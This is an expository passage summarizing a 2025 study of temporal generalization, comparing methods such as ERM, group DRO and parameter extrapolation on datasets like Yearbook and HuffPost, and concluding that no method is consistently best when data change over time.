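The broadest recent comparison is by Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*. They reran the Yearbook, FMoW-Time, HuffPost and arXiv tasks in a streaming setting, with ERM on all past data, group DRO, IRM, CORAL and two methods for continual learning. They also tested four ways to build a model for the future from the sequence of past models, each of which starts from its predecessor and trains on the newest period:

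- Use the latest model as it is.
- Average the parameters of past models.
- Shrink all the latest model's parameters by the same factor, which may make it less overconfident.
- Extend the recent trend in the parameters, using $\theta_t+c\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$ for a chosen step size $c$.

No method was consistently best across the four datasets. Shrinking the parameters helped a little on two other tasks, modelling and summarizing news text, but did poorly on the Wild-Time data. Extending the trend usually did worse than using the latest model.

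To find out why, Madaan and colleagues chose $c$ for the summarization task using future data, which would be unavailable in practice. The best value changed so much from month to month that one month's best value would have been a poor guide to the next. It was sometimes negative, so a step back toward the previous model would have worked better than a step forward.

They argue that no algorithm can guarantee good performance if the future may differ from the past in arbitrary ways, and that progress depends on finding justified assumptions about how data change. Group DRO assumes that future data will be a mixture of past groups, which is hard to justify for portraits, headlines or research topics that keep changing.
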